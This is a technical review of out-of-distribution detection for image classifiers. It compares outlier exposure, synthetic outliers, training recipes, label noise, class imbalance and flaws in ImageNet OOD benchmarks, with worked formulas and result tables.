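In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues used auxiliary images from different classes than the test outliers. For the CIFAR classifiers, the auxiliary images came from 597 ImageNet classes. For ImageNet-200, they came from the other 800 classes of standard ImageNet. Each cell below gives the result for ordinary training, then for Outlier Exposure.

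| Training data | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 → 0.948 | 0.907 → 0.960 | 95.06% → 94.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 → 0.883 | 0.778 → 0.814 | 77.25% → 76.84% |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 → 0.848 | 0.901 → 0.890 | 86.37% → 85.82% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them. Tiny ImageNet, one of the near OOD datasets for CIFAR, contains photographs similar to the auxiliary ones, although the classes differ. The gain on far OOD data for CIFAR-10 fits this explanation less well, but a method that used no outliers did slightly better on that data, with an AUROC of 0.967.

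Li and colleagues argue that training on outliers does not correct the basic error of classifier-based detection, and their small experiment shows the same dependence on similarity. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in an extra outlier class. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

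A benchmark in *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) separates training and test outliers more strictly, using far outliers for training when the test outliers are near, and the reverse. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead takes the ID data and the outliers from the same source, with 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers. Across several test datasets, Outlier Exposure had an average AUROC of 0.858 but an FPR95 of 69%. The paper's new variant reduced the FPR95 to 64% but also lowered the AUROC to 0.808, so which method is better depends on the threshold.

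### Synthetic outliers

If detectors learn mainly to detect inputs that resemble their training outliers, generating outliers close to the ID classes might help with the hardest cases. Generating outliers would also help where real ones are scarce. *AP-OOD* (2026) cites sound recordings from factory machines, which include plenty of normal operation but few defects.

One simple method, MixOE, blends each ID image with an outlier. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the formula as

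$$\tilde{x} = \alpha\, x_{\text{ID}} + (1-\alpha)\, x_{\text{out}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the ID image. Training makes the network less confident as the outlier's share grows. In the *OpenOOD v1.5* comparison, MixOE reached a near OOD AUROC of only 0.887 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.948 for plain Outlier Exposure.

VOS creates artificial points in the network's internal representation, in regions where ID examples of each class are rare, so it needs no outlier images. Its near OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.877, about the same as ordinary training. By contrast, *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) supports using generated near outliers. In that study, CIFAR-100 networks were trained with SVHN, CIFAR-10 or generated images as outliers, then tested on detecting Tiny ImageNet, which none of them had seen.

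*RODEO* (2025) compared four sources of outliers on nine datasets. Its detectors also had to withstand adversarial attacks, but the AUROC values below are for unaltered images. "Adaptive" outliers are synthetic images fitted to each ID dataset, while "prompted" ones come from a simpler use of text prompts.

| ID data | Random noise | ImageNet | Prompted | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.644 | 0.873 | 0.582 | 0.874 |
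| MNIST | 0.601 | 0.900 | 0.805 | 0.994 |
| MVTec (industrial objects) | 0.419 | 0.646 | 0.550 | 0.615 |
| Head CT scans | 0.590 | 0.618 | 0.699 | 0.873 |
| Brain MRI scans | 0.453 | 0.693 | 0.686 | 0.763 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 0.534 | 0.756 | 0.596 | 0.840 |

Adaptive outliers had no real advantage over ImageNet for natural photographs and did slightly worse on industrial objects. They helped most on medical scans, probably because a network can tell a scan from an ImageNet photograph without learning anything about abnormal scans. The weak results for prompted images show that a realistic appearance is not enough to make synthetic outliers useful.

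*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) used a generative model to add unfamiliar objects to street photographs. The researchers kept the number of training images at 10,702 and varied how many contained these objects. Using a quarter of the outliers gave most of the benefit, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary objects.

The painted objects came from 90 classes, 20 of which also appeared in the test data. Removing those 20 lowered performance, which the paper attributes to reduced variety and not to the loss of matching classes. But the removal changed both, so either could explain the drop.

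The benefit of extra outliers also levels off for text. *DROID* (2025), which detects user requests that a chatbot cannot handle, combined unrelated text with synthetic outliers in the network's internal representation. Adding more than a few hundred of each helped little.

### ID images in the auxiliary set

Large collections from the web often contain the very classes that the network is supposed to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images themselves from Tiny Images, but other pictures of cats and trucks may have remained. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes such a set as a mixture,

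$$p_{\text{aux}}(x) = (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{ID}}(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the share of true outliers. The network then receives conflicting instructions, because the loss rewards confidence on a labelled cat and uncertainty on an unlabelled one.

The formula of Bitterwolf and colleagues gives the size of this effect for an ideal classifier. For an ID image unlike any true outlier, $r$ becomes $1/(1+\lambda(1-\pi))$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, ten classes and an auxiliary set that is 10% ID images, the highest possible confidence falls from 1 to 0.96. If 90% are ID images, it falls to 0.72. Clear outliers would still score 0.1, so the detector could separate them from these ID images.

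Contamination does more damage when it is uneven across ID classes. Suppose cats make up a tenth of both the ID data and the auxiliary set, which contains no other ID class. Confidence on clear images of cats would fall to 0.70, while confidence on other ID classes could still reach 1, so most of the false alarms would be cats.

WOODS, a method from *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022), learns from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images. The detector is trained to label as much of the mixture as possible as OOD, while limiting false alarms and classification errors on a separate set of labelled ID images. Because it must accept nearly all the labelled ID images, it cannot easily reject similar images in the mixture. For CIFAR-10, with random web images making up 10% of the mixture, the FPR95 was 5.7% on SVHN and 19.1% on scenes. With a larger share of outliers, these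 figures fell to 2.4% and 12.5%, and classification accuracy stayed near 94.7%.

Some experiments with mixtures are easier than they appear because the training outliers come from the same dataset as the test outliers. For example, a detector tested on SVHN has already been trained on unlabeled SVHN images. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) follows the standard version of this set-up, in which 90% of the mixture is ID. Such overlap could be realistic for a deployed system that keeps receiving the same kinds of unfamiliar input, but it doesn't test detection of new kinds.

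Synthetic outliers can contain ID objects too. In the street-scene study, the generative model sometimes altered nearby cars or people while adding a new object. The researchers restored those areas so that the detector would not learn to treat ordinary road users as outliers.

### Effects on classification accuracy

Training on outliers usually lowers accuracy on ordinary ID images only slightly. Hendrycks and colleagues found that applying Outlier Exposure to a trained CIFAR-10 network raised its error rate from 5.16% to 5.27%. When they used the outliers from the start of training, the error rate was 4.26%, lower than with ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on all three of their datasets. Abbasi and Gagné's dustbin class lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy more, from 90.5% to 88.6%, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found no loss of accuracy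 with a similar extra class.

One method, UDG, did much worse. It sorts an unlabelled auxiliary set into ID and OOD images during training. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, its accuracy on ImageNet-200 was 68%, compared with 86% for ordinary training. The auxiliary set contained no ID classes, so it may not have suited the method.

Training with outliers can reduce accuracy more under covariate shift. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with the same 597 ImageNet classes as outliers. They tested it on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other damage, and on STL-10 and CINIC-10, which contain the same kinds of object from other sources. Accuracy was over 10% lower than with ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found that OOD-aware networks were more robust to noise, so the effect may depend on the method and the type of shift.

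Part of the loss may come from the choice of outliers. STL-10, CINIC-10 and the auxiliary outlier set all include photographs from ImageNet. A network that has learned to assign low confidence to pictures that resemble ImageNet photographs could also assign low confidence to an ImageNet photograph of a cat, even though "cat" is one of its classes.

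## Fifty-six networks trained on the same images in different ways

Outlier Exposure changes a classifier's training to improve detection. Many other detectors are *post-hoc*, meaning they compute a score from an already trained classifier. Developers usually train that classifier for accuracy, so it matters whether the methods that raise accuracy also help detection.

Earlier work suggested that the way a network is trained affects how well it detects OOD data. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) trained two kinds of network, VGG16 and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 and used Tiny ImageNet as OOD data. They trained each network three times, once with randomly altered images, once with altered images and a varying learning rate, and once with neither. Each run lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the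 training images. After every tenth epoch, they tested two detectors, the maximum softmax probability and OpenMax, which compares the network's outputs with typical outputs for each class.

AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy. The best epochs of the three DenseNet runs had accuracies of 89.8%, 93.1% and 94.6%, and the maximum softmax probability gave AUROCs of 0.824, 0.848 and 0.875, respectively.

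There were exceptions. VGG16's accuracy rose from 91.2% in the second run to 92.0% in the third, but its AUROC fell from 0.845 to 0.814. Detectors also missed more outliers in the most accurate epochs, which Henriksson and colleagues attributed to overfitting and to overlap between the two datasets. Most of their comparisons are between early and late versions of the same network. A half-trained network may be bad at both classification and outlier detection, so these comparisons are weak evidence about how two fully trained networks will compare.

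### One architecture and one dataset

Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 networks that were all trained on ImageNet and all used ResNet-50, a common design for image classifiers. Earlier studies had often varied the architecture or the dataset too. A larger network may be more accurate and also have different internal activity, and a new dataset changes how hard OOD images are to detect. With the architecture and dataset fixed, differences in detection must come from the training recipe or from random variation between runs.

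The training recipes included the original for ResNet-50, which serves as the baseline, and *adversarial training*, which uses images altered to mislead the network. Others used *data augmentation* (altered copies of the training images) or had the network learn image features before the labels. The newest recipes combined several techniques. None of the recipes was designed for OOD detection.

The researchers ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every network, using eight OOD datasets ranging from near OOD photographs to MNIST digits and synthetic test images. They tuned the detectors' settings separately for each network because the defaults might have favoured the baseline.

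The baseline's accuracy was 76.19%. Among networks with accuracy up to that level, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Among those above it, the correlation was −0.082, and over all networks it was 0.04. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Adversarial training produced most of the networks below the baseline. The least accurate had an accuracy of 54.6% and an average AUROC of 0.706, while some with mild adversarial training came within a percentage point of the baseline's accuracy and had AUROCs of about 0.88.

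The published correlation of −0.082 appears to count each pairing of network and detector separately, so large differences between detectors obscure the trend. Averaging the figures in the paper's results table over the detectors first gives a correlation of about −0.5 for the 26 networks more accurate than the baseline. The decline is clearer for a typical detector than the published figure indicates. However, each recipe produced only one network, so some of the differences between networks may be due to chance.

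Accuracy is still a poor predictor of how well an individual network detects out-of-distribution data. AugMix, which blends altered copies of a single image, and MixUp, which blends two different images, both gave an accuracy of about 77.6%. The average AUROC was 0.897 for AugMix and 0.841 for MixUp.

### Mixed images and mixed labels

MixUp combines both the pixels and the labels of two training images. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, define the new example as

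$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ is its label written as a list of class probabilities, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6, the first image shows a dog and the second a cat. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 in the dog image and 0.2 in the cat image, its new value is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2$, or 0.62. The result looks like two overlaid photographs, and its label is 60% dog and 40% cat.

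CutMix instead pastes a rectangle from one image onto the other. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) sets the rectangle's width and height to $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and a 224 × 224 pixel image, the patch is about 142 pixels on each side and covers 40% of the image. If the patch comes from the cat photograph, the label is again 60% dog and 40% cat.

Mixed labels limit how confident the network can become before its loss rises. With an ordinary dog label, the loss keeps falling as the dog's *logit*, the number the network produces for dog before softmax, rises further above the others. With the mixed label, the loss is lowest when the network gives dog a probability of 0.6 and cat 0.4, which requires a gap between their logits of only $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 would raise the loss from 0.67 to 1.23.

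This discourages large gaps between logits, and the effect seems to carry over to ordinary photographs. Krumpl and colleagues found that after training with mixed images, the largest logits covered a narrower range and their values for ID and OOD images overlapped more. The table gives the FPR95 for two detectors on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, and the average across all detectors and OOD datasets.

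| Training recipe | ID accuracy | Largest logit | ReAct | Average of all detectors and datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% | 42.1% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% | 52.9% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% | 62.9% |

TorchVision 2 uses MixUp and CutMix together with stronger augmentation, label smoothing and other techniques, so its results cannot be attributed to mixed images alone.

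ReAct depends on how activations in the network's last layer before the output differ between ID and OOD images. In the baseline network, the average activation of each unit is nearly constant for ID images, but lower and more variable for OOD images. ReAct caps unusually high activations before computing its score, which affects OOD images more. Training with mixed images changed this pattern and also made activations smaller and less varied. TorchVision 2 increased the share of near-zero activations more than a hundredfold.

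Yun and colleagues reported that CutMix improves OOD detection and reduces overconfidence. The later finding does not strictly contradict theirs, because it is an average over 21 detectors and a particular set of OOD images, and CutMix may help in other settings. But lower confidence overall does not necessarily improve detection, because AUROC depends only on how ID and OOD images rank relative to each other.

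### Outputs and internal features

Detectors that use more of the network's internal activity were less sensitive to the training recipe. KNN measures how far an image's features are from those of its nearest training images. GRAM records how features vary together at several layers and checks whether a new image falls within the range seen in training. The table summarises the AUROC of both detectors over the 56 networks, alongside that of the maximum softmax probability, which uses only the output.

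| Detector | Correctly classified ID images against OOD | Misclassified ID images against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| KNN | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

The maximum softmax probability detects the network's mistakes fairly well, but it tends to confuse them with OOD images. GRAM cannot detect mistakes at all, but it separates OOD images just as well from misclassified ID images as from correctly classified ones.

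These figures help to explain why AUROC rises with accuracy among the weaker networks. If a network's ID accuracy is $a$, a detector's overall AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two AUROCs on the right compare OOD images with correctly classified and misclassified ID images. With the values for the maximum softmax probability, an increase in accuracy from 55% to 76% raises the overall AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85, even though the detector is no better on either group. GRAM would gain nothing. The formula cannot explain the decline above the baseline, however, because there Krumpl and colleagues found that detection became worse for both groups of ID images.

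They also measured how much of the variation in AUROC came from each part of the experiment. The type of OOD data accounted for 34.2%, the recipe alone for 9.7% and the detector alone for 7.1%. The pairing of recipe and detector accounted for another 21.1%, so the best detector depends on how the network was trained. On iNaturalist, for example, ReAct did better than the largest logit with the baseline network but worse with TorchVision 2. Without the near OOD datasets, which were hard for every detector, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

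A benchmark that tests detectors on a single network can therefore give a misleading ranking. SCALE, which adjusts internal activations, had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, 5.15, but its results varied widely between training recipes. GRAM had an average rank of 6.54, but its results were steadier, and its AUROC was on average only 1.7 percentage points below its baseline value. For a network with an unusual or heavily regularised recipe, Krumpl and colleagues recommend using detectors like GRAM and KNN, or testing the chosen detector on that network.

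In a smaller test, four vision transformers, which have a different type of architecture, were more accurate than the ResNet-50s but no better for OOD detection. KNN and GRAM again held up comparatively well.

### Wrong labels in the training data

All 56 networks learned from the same ImageNet labels. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) kept the images the same and changed the labels. For CIFAR-10, they used three people's labels for each image. Taking the majority answer made 9% of the labels wrong, taking one answer at random made 17% wrong, and choosing a wrong answer whenever anyone gave one made 40% wrong.

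For each of these label sets, they created two artificial versions with the same error rate, one in which every label had the same chance of being wrong and one in which each class was confused with the others as often as in the human labels. They did the same for CIFAR-100 and for a set of clothing photographs. They trained three architectures three times on each label set and saved two versions of each run, which produced 396 classifiers. They then tested 20 detectors on these classifiers, using correctly labelled test images and seven OOD datasets.

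The median AUROC fell by more than 5% when 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. The table shows each detector's AUROC with its best classifier when the labels contained human errors.

| Detector | Correct labels | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.825 |
| KNN | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.863 |
| GRAM | 0.945 | 0.895 | 0.888 | 0.886 |

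The lowest error rate already caused much of the damage. Uniformly random errors usually did more harm than human ones. With 17% of labels wrong, for example, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability was 0.807 with random errors and 0.851 with human errors. People tend to mislabel particular classes and ambiguous images, so a network can learn to be uncertain about those and confident about the rest. Random errors have no such pattern, so they make the network less confident about every image.

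Wrong labels also lower accuracy, which reduces AUROC through the formula above. Across all the classifiers, the maximum softmax probability separated misclassified ID images from OOD images with a median AUROC of only about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The corresponding ImageNet figure was 0.677, and every detector did better than guessing on the baseline ImageNet network. The difficulty of separating these images may be worse in small networks or after training on bad labels.

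GRAM was the best detector overall in the label-noise experiments, but only with a ResNet. With the other two architectures, it often had an AUROC below 0.5. Its steady performance across 56 versions of one ResNet therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work on a different architecture.

Stopping training early helped almost every detector. MixUp makes wrong labels harder to memorise. When Zhang and colleagues replaced 20% of CIFAR-10's labels at random, the final error rate on correctly labelled test images was 16.6% with ordinary training and 6.4% with a strong form of MixUp. But the ImageNet results suggest that MixUp could harm a detector even while it protects accuracy. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues left training methods designed for noisy labels to later work.

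### Unequal class sizes

Many real datasets are *long-tailed*, with a few common classes and many rare ones. In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the ordinary, balanced CIFAR-10 and on a long-tailed version in which the largest class, airplanes, had 100 times as many images as the smallest, trucks. They averaged the results over six OOD datasets. Each cell gives the figure for balanced classes, then for long-tailed ones.

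| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.859 → 0.723 | 52.5% → 66.1% | 93.5% → 72.3% |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.967 → 0.899 | 14.6% → 34.8% | 92.8% → 73.3% |
| SOFL | 0.967 → 0.911 | 14.6% → 35.0% | 89.1% → 54.4% |

SOFL, another method that trains with outliers, had by far the lowest accuracy on the long-tailed data but the highest AUROC of the three. This agrees with the observation in *EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang, 2023) that a classifier's ability to detect OOD inputs is not strongly correlated with its accuracy.

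The comparison changes the amount of data as well as the balance. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the usual design, in which class sizes decrease exponentially. If the largest class keeps all 5,000 images, the smallest has 50, and the training set shrinks from 50,000 images to about 12,400. Training on a balanced set of 12,400 images would show how much of the decline comes from imbalance alone.

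Still, the errors vary with class size. After Outlier Exposure, the network's features for rare classes such as horses and ships overlapped heavily with those of OOD images, while features for common classes remained separate. Standard corrections for unequal classes didn't solve the problem. For instance, giving rare classes more weight in training slightly lowered the AUROC, from 0.899 to 0.893. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the network to separate its features for rare classes from those for outliers, which raised the AUROC to 0.910.

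Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, found a second error in the same kind of network. Detectors tend to flag images from rare classes as OOD, but they also tend to accept OOD images that the classifier assigns to common classes. The researchers derived a correction for both errors:

$$P_{\text{bal}}(\text{ID} \mid x) = P(\text{ID} \mid x)\sum_y \gamma_y(x)\,\frac{P(y \mid x, \text{ID})}{P(y)}$$

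Here $P(\text{ID} \mid x)$ is the detector's estimated probability that image $x$ is ID, $P(y)$ is the share of class $y$ in the training data, and $\gamma_y(x)$ is an adjustment the network learns.

Suppose two classes make up 90% and 10% of the training images, and $\gamma$ is fixed at 0.5. For an image that the classifier assigns entirely to the rare class, the sum is $0.5/0.1$, or 5, so an estimate of 0.15 becomes 0.75. For an image assigned entirely to the common class, the sum is $0.5/0.9$, or 0.56, so an estimate of 0.8 becomes 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the correction reverses both decisions.

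A fixed $\gamma$ can also give impossible results, since an estimate of 0.3 for the rare class would become 1.5. When Liu and colleagues trained with a fixed value on long-tailed CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.901 to 0.898. It rose to 0.922 when the network learned a value for each image and class, so the benefit depends on the learned adjustment as well as the class frequencies.

Long-tailed ImageNet was much harder. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of only 0.538, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The best combination of methods reached 0.758, but its FPR95 was still 75%.

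Part of the decline on long-tailed data comes from how researchers test the networks. Liu and colleagues kept CIFAR-10's original test set, in which every class is equally common, so class frequencies differ between training and testing (a label shift). If trucks were as rare in actual use as in the training set, mistakes on them would contribute little to the average error. Weighting classes equally is more appropriate when the rare classes are the important ones, such as an uncommon disease.

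### The number of classes and images

Dividing the same images into more classes made little difference to the best detection scores. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 with each of its two sets of labels, one with 100 narrow classes and one with 20 broad ones. With correct labels, the best AUROC of the maximum softmax probability was 0.805 for 20 classes and 0.799 for 100. For KNN it was 0.842 and 0.833, while GRAM did slightly better with 100 classes, at 0.829 against 0.821. The number of classes alone may therefore not explain why detection is usually harder on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

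These differences are small compared with the gap between the two datasets, since the maximum softmax probability reached 0.913 on CIFAR-10. The number of labels therefore explains little of that gap. The images themselves and the number of examples of each kind of object may matter more. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images for each of its narrow classes as CIFAR-10 has for each class.

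None of these experiments varied only the number of training images. The closest evidence comes from varying the data used to set up a detector after the classifier is trained. Some detectors compare an image's features with the average features of each class. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues calculated these averages either from the full training set, where many labels were wrong, or from a much smaller validation set with correct labels. Two detectors based on Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features vary together, worked better with the larger set despite its wrong labels. GRAM did slightly better with the smaller set.

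## What detectors for ImageNet models actually detect

Every AUROC for an ImageNet network depends on which images the researchers chose as OOD. If those images come from a different source, a detector can score well by picking up differences in style. If some of them show ImageNet objects, a detector's correct decision can count as an error.

### Different datasets and different meanings

In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2020) objected to treating any dataset other than the training set as OOD. CIFAR-10 photographs have an object in the foreground, so a detector can use simple image statistics to distinguish them from noise, house numbers or scenery. Tiny ImageNet also shows objects, which seems to make it a harder test, but it shares some of CIFAR-10's categories, including dogs, cats, frogs and birds. Datasets also carry traces of how people collected and processed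 the images, and a detector may respond mainly to those traces.

They argue that the task determines which differences from the training data should count as anomalies. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises furniture should still call it a bed. Neither system should flag an image just because it came from a new camera or was compressed differently.

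Ahmed and Courville recommend training a classifier on all but one class of a dataset, testing whether a detector flags the missing class, and repeating this for every class. This keeps the source of the images constant. For finer distinctions, they propose small subsets of ImageNet, such as six kinds of spider or twelve kinds of hound. They found that detection improved when the network was also trained to predict how far an image had been rotated. This raised classification accuracy too, from 95.9% to 96.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.5% to 89.0% on STL-10.

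### ImageNet objects in the OOD test sets

*In or Out?* counts an image as OOD for an ImageNet network only if it shows no object from the 1,000 classes, even in the background. The researchers looked through 400 random images from each common test set and found that many contained objects from those classes.

| OOD test set | Images showing an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
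| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a dataset's categories overlap with ImageNet's. Places has a "hayfield" category, for instance, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other cases, an image happens to contain an ImageNet object, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

This contamination limits how good a detector's score can be. Suppose a share $c$ of a test set shows ID objects, and the detector accepts 95% of those images, as it does other ID images. Then

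$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{measured}} = 0.95\,c + (1-c)\,\text{FPR95}_{\text{true}}$$

On Places, where $c$ is 0.595, a perfect detector would have a measured FPR95 of 56.5%. Two detectors with true values of 10% and 30% would have measured values of 60.6% and 68.7%, so the difference between them would shrink from 20 percentage points to 8.1.

The actual effect was similar. For a vision transformer using maximum softmax probability, removing the ID images lowered FPR95 by 19.6 percentage points on Places and 25.6 on Species. With Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 fell by 26.3 points on Places and 33.2 on Species.

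Contamination can also penalise the better network. One picture of a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, had oranges in the background. The vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, which the evaluation counted as an error. A ResNet-50 wrongly guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success.

The researchers therefore built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. Their best combination of network and detector still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it tended to confuse with bagels. A network trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, which has a fur seal class, identified 92% of the fur seals, so the photographs contain enough detail to tell the animals apart.

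They also tested detectors on simple artificial images, such as a plain black picture, which a broken or covered camera might produce. With a ConvNeXt network, Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while the maximum softmax probability rejected them all. With at least some networks, Mahalanobis distance was still among the better detectors on natural photographs.

### New classes without a new source

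NINCO removes ID objects but takes its images from several outside collections, so a detector could still respond to the change of source. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) takes its OOD images from ImageNet-21K, which is also the source of the usual 1,000 classes. It excludes categories broader or narrower than a known class, all living things, and objects that people confuse, such as violas and violins, leaving 31,807 images in 637 classes.

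They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC for six of the detectors. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes, so a detector of new classes should treat its images as normal. In the last column, a detector also has to flag known objects that the network misclassifies.

| Detector | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD | All errors, ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD |
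|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.869 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.404 | 0.841 |
| Largest cosine similarity | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.363 | 0.848 |
| ViM (features and logits) | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.359 | 0.825 |
| ASH-B (altered activations) | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.462 | 0.810 |
| KNN | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.369 | 0.550 |

The newer detectors beat maximum softmax probability by up to 5.5 percentage points on OpenImage-O, but by at most 0.9 points on ImageNet-OOD. Every value in the third column is below 0.5, so the detectors tended to rank a drawing of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of an unknown one. The newer detectors did this more often than maximum softmax probability did.

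One photograph of an ostrich illustrates the effect. ViM originally rated it more normal than over 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the network was still 98% confident in the right answer, but ViM rated the photograph more normal than only 62% of those images. Maximum softmax probability still rated it more normal than 95% of them.

The detectors were also tested on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so it has no training distribution, and every comparison should give an AUROC of about 0.5. ImageNet-OOD gave this result, but the detectors flagged blurred photographs as unusual and ranked noisy ones as more normal than ordinary photographs. Part of a detector's response to blur and noise may therefore not depend on what the network learned.

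The largest logit's small gain over the maximum softmax probability came from giving more normal scores to ID images that the network had *misclassified*. The two detectors ranked the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically, and the largest logit was no better on correctly classified ID images. Giving misclassified images more normal scores helps to find new classes but makes mistakes harder to catch, which explains why the ranking of the two detectors reverses in the last column.

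*In or Out?* reported better results for newer detectors, several of which clearly beat the baseline on NINCO. The difference may come from the networks, since the gains were largest for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, whereas Yang and colleagues used ordinary convolutional networks. The test sets also differ in that more than half of NINCO's classes are species of living things, which ImageNet-OOD leaves out.

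### Uncertainty, distance and membership

Li and colleagues argue that better test sets cannot solve the underlying problem, because a classifier does not estimate the quantity that OOD detection needs. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is OOD, the probability that an image $x$ is one of them is

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\,p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{\pi\,p_{\text{OOD}}(x) + (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{ID}}(x)}$$

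An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each known class, assuming that one of them is correct. It does not estimate the in-distribution density $p_{\text{ID}}$ or the out-of-distribution density $p_{\text{OOD}}$. A density model estimates $p_{\text{ID}}$ but not $p_{\text{OOD}}$.

A classifier can be uncertain about an ID image because the image shows more than one class. Suppose an ImageNet photograph shows a laptop next to a coffee mug, both ImageNet classes, and the network gives each a probability of 0.48. A detector that flags images as OOD when their highest probability is below 0.7 will flag this one, although the network has recognised both objects. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet photographs with more than one correct label. Detectors based on the classifier's output separated these from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

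Conversely, the features of an OOD image can fall among those of a known class. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features $h$ are from the average features $\mu_c$ of the nearest class:

$$d^2(x) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how features vary within classes. A network that only has to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks might manage with two features, one for fur and one for wheels. Suppose both have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, and the average cat scores 5 for fur and 0 for wheels. A dog that scores 4.5 and 0.5 has a squared distance of $0.5^2 + 0.5^2$, or 0.5. A partly hidden cat that scores 3.5 and 1 has a squared distance of $1.5^2 + 1^2$, or 3.25. The detector therefore ranks the dog as more normal than the cat. The shape of the muzzle would separate them, but the network had no reason to learn it.

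Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on these three classes. It was 95% accurate, but Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Confidence can fail on OOD images as well. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues cite the "striped" category of Textures, on which the output-based detectors did little better than guessing. This example is weaker because *In or Out?* reports that images in the category often show zebras, for which a confident answer would be correct.

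To estimate how much useful information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images. It still made errors, which they call irreducible for any detector that uses features. This claim is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss more complicated differences, and because they took the features only from the layer just before the output, while detectors such as GRAM use several layers.

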